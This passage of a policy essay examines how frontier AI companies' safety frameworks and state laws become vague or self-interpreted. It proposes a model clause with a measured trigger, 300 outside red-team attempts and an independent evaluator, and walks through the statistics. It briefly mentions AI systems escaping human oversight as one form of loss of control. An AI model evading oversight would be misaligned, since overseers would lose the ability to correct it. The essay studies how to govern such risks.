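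Stelling and colleagues found that several provisions became vaguer in Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision, which the company had presented as a clarification. The older version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI "substantially accelerating" AI research. The new version compared progress only with "historical rates", and it also let the company justify a release by how little risk the model added relative to competitors' models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally.

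Even so, some companies have strengthened their commitments or let outsiders check their work. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the institute's ranking after publishing a more detailed framework. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it was unsure whether they were required, and it later let METR examine its research from the inside. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. These evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to hide how it interprets its own commitments, but the company has not said that they could overrule it.

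### Laws that a regulator or court can interpret

Domestic law offers better protection against regulated parties deciding for themselves what a rule means, but it can also be diluted, mostly before it takes effect. A judge cannot enforce a duty that legislators have removed. New York's lawmakers dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models before anyone could test it in court, and California's dropped the requirement for independent audits.

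A law that relies on companies' own frameworks can also bring back self-interpretation. Stelling and colleagues point out that California's law leaves it legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's framework. If a company promises only that it "may consider" a pause, that promise is almost impossible to break. Such a law could encourage companies to promise less. So far there is some evidence of the opposite, since the Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

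The unpublished federal standard in the United States shows that taking the decision away from the company is not enough. Whoever makes it also has to give reasons, and someone has to be able to appeal it.

A better hypothesis would therefore be based on the parties' powers rather than on who they are. Deadlock is a risk wherever one unwilling party can stop the rest. Dilution is a risk wherever the party under a duty can rewrite it or bargain over its wording, and self-interpretation is a risk wherever nobody but that party can rule on a hard case. Europe's law looks best on self-interpretation, although it is still largely untested.

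### Objections to the analogy

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so agreement should be much easier among them than among 128 governments. If each party independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a clause, nine companies would all accept it 63 per cent of the time, and 128 governments would all accept it about once in 700 attempts. The companies should also be easier to regulate. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the small number of firms makes frontier development "relatively legible to the law".

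This advantage disappears if a few holdouts are the real problem. If two parties are reluctant and all the others are certain to accept, a clause has the same chance of passing whether there are nine parties or 128. The group of companies is also likely to grow, because any given ability keeps getting cheaper. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost falls about tenfold each year.

The companies also share a commercial interest in avoiding disaster. An accident at one could bring lawsuits and strict regulation for all of them, whereas an army may gain an advantage from a weapon that its enemies have given up. This shared interest probably explains some of their spending on safety. But a company that takes a risk keeps most of the profit and bears only part of the damage.

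Suppose releasing a model a month early with weaker filters earns a company $200 million and adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected damage is $500 million, so the early release is a net loss for the world. But if the company would pay only a tenth of the damage before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is $50 million, leaving it an expected gain of $150 million. Governments also have a shared interest in avoiding accidents with autonomous weapons, but that has not been enough to produce a treaty.

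The most persuasive objection is that vague terms are useful while the science is still changing. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, found that even long discussions of "loss of control" often fail to establish what control is. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose some of it through AI far below superhuman level, without any AI taking control. A law that defined "loss of control" a few years ago would probably have covered only AI systems that escape human oversight and missed these cases.

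Stelling and colleagues distinguish two purposes of a safety framework. A company can use it to learn how to manage new risks, which requires flexibility, or outsiders can use it to hold the company to account, which requires promises they can check. They found that current frameworks suit the first purpose better, although new laws increasingly assume the second.

Uncertain science is a good reason to leave a numerical threshold open, but not to let the company judge whether its own model has crossed it. A rule can name an outside evaluator or set a date for reviewing the threshold before anyone knows how dangerous the next model will be.

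### The danger of fixing the wrong line

Setting precise rules early has already caused trouble in AI law. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments' efforts relied largely on the idea that models improve through ever larger pretraining, the first stage of training. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Ball added in April that many thresholds would have missed the new reasoning models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. California still adopted a compute threshold that September.

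A limit on pretraining loss, the measure of text prediction that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed, could repeat the mistake. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

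Companies could also game a loss limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a "viable safety case" (a structured argument that a model is safe enough), because the limit at least involves a concrete measurement.

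A precise threshold that is slightly wrong can therefore still be more useful than a vague one, provided that somebody can change it. If only a legislature can do so, the error may last for years, but a company with that power may change a threshold that was right. A sensible compromise is to make the threshold easy to tighten and slow to loosen, and to add a broadly worded term covering dangers that the measurement misses.

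### "Adequate safeguards" rewritten as a clause

The promise "we will apply adequate safeguards" could become the following clause on biological weapons. The figures are illustrative, and experts would have to choose the real ones.

1. **Trigger.** Before a company releases a model or gives more than 100 employees access to it, an evaluator runs a trial. Beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as making a weapon. Half of them use the model and half use only the tools available in 2021. The company must meet the required result unless the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise in success is below 10 percentage points. It must also do so if the evaluator finds other strong evidence that the model gives comparable help.
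2. **Required result.** Outside testers make 300 separate attempts to get forbidden help from the model, and none succeeds.
3. **Judge.** The regulator appoints the evaluator, who designs both tests and decides whether the company has passed. The company may appeal to a court.
4. **Deadline.** The evaluator decides within 45 days of receiving the model. Until then, the company may not release the model or widen access to it.
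5. **Amendments.** The regulator reviews the figures every six months and publishes its reasons for any change. A stricter figure applies at once. A looser one applies only after 90 days' notice.

Suppose again that 10 per cent of beginners succeed without the model and 15 per cent succeed with it. Under this clause, whether that difference matters depends on a calculation. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

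√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 200 + 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.033

The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rise could be anywhere from −1.5 to 11.5 points. Because that interval includes a rise of 10 points, the company has to meet the required result. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 9.6 points, and the company no longer has to meet it. The clause therefore gives companies a reason to run larger trials, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would give them a reason to run small ones.

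Similar reasoning applies to the 300 attempts. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Observing 300 failures is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent, but it is weaker evidence about real attackers, who learn from each other and can all reuse one successful method.

Each addition has a cost, and somebody has a reason to resist it.

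| Addition | Main cost | Who would resist |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trigger | At $5,000 a participant, the larger trial costs $4 million and covers only one danger | Smaller companies, and officials who fear that a public threshold helps attackers |
| Required result | One success blocks a release, and strict filters also refuse some legitimate research | Sales teams and biologists |
| Outside judge | More people see trade secrets, and qualified evaluators are scarce | Company leaders |
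| Deadline | A model may wait 45 days while a rival releases one, and evaluators may have to rush | Companies in a close race, and the evaluators |
| Amendment rule | A figure that is too strict stays in force for at least 90 more days | Companies with a careless competitor, and campaigners who oppose any loosening |

The trigger would require a big change in practice. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human trials of this kind on the flagship models it assessed. Ball notes that companies also update their models constantly, sometimes almost weekly. A new trial for every update would be impossible, so the clause would need another rule, such as automated tests after each update and a full trial once a year.

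Company leaders would probably fight hardest over the evaluator, because it could stop them from selling a finished product. The clause still contains terms open to interpretation, such as "strong evidence" and "comparable help", but the company no longer decides what they mean. The institute's reviewers found that developers' payments to outside testers limited the testers' independence, so a levy on the whole industry would be a better way to fund the evaluator.

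Confidentiality is harder to solve. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in its report, but METR was free to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. That freedom seems a reasonable minimum for any evaluator, but the public must still trust the evaluator's reading of evidence that outsiders cannot see.

Ball would instead have government authorise several private bodies, which would compete to certify companies that chose to take part. Certified companies would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This scheme might produce more evaluators faster, and the protection would give companies a reason to accept them. But a company that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one, a risk Ball recognises and tries to guard against. The protection would also reduce companies' financial incentive to prevent misuse.

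The deadline covers employees' access because a model can cause harm before its release, as the Hugging Face hack showed. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The clause also discourages the company from delaying, since it cannot release the model until the evaluator decides. If it could release the model without a decision, it could gain by handing over its data slowly.

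Under the amendment rule, Anthropic could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. A change announced on 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. Anthropic would have had to protect the model against the additional insiders, delay the launch or persuade the regulator that the old standard was a mistake.

A company that adopted this clause voluntarily could later drop it, and a competitor could ignore it from the start. A law would solve both problems within one country, but it would not stop a foreign developer from releasing a similar model without filters. To prevent that, a government would need an agreement with the developer's government.
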